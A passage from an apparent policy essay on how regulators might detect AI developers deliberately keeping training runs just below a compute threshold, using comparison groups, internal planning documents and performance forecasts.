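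Separating developers that have already crossed the compute line from those that haven't would help. Ewens and colleagues included only companies that had been below the threshold the year before, and at the $700 million threshold they looked only at newly listed companies, because these had the most to gain from staying below. Developers that haven't yet crossed the compute line are in a similar position. If five of them stop at 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP while developers that have already crossed the line continue to exceed it, avoidance is a better explanation than a general change in training methods.

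With so few models, regulators will probably learn more from developers' internal documents than from statistics. Suppose a developer reserves enough chips for 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, then, a week after its lawyers describe the new duties, cuts the plan to 9.7 × 10^25. A regulator could suspect avoidance without data on other models. If the plan changed because a supplier delivered the chips late, the purchase records should show that.

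A change of plan isn't evidence of avoidance unless the regulator knows the reason for it. The Harvard Note could not distinguish honest revisions of agencies' labels from corrected attempts at avoidance. Developers would also learn to put 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP in the original plan, leaving no change to find. The performance forecasts are useful because they can show which size a developer had reason to choose. If it compared several sizes and its own forecasts favored 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, the regulator can ask why it chose a training run that was 25% smaller and just below the line.
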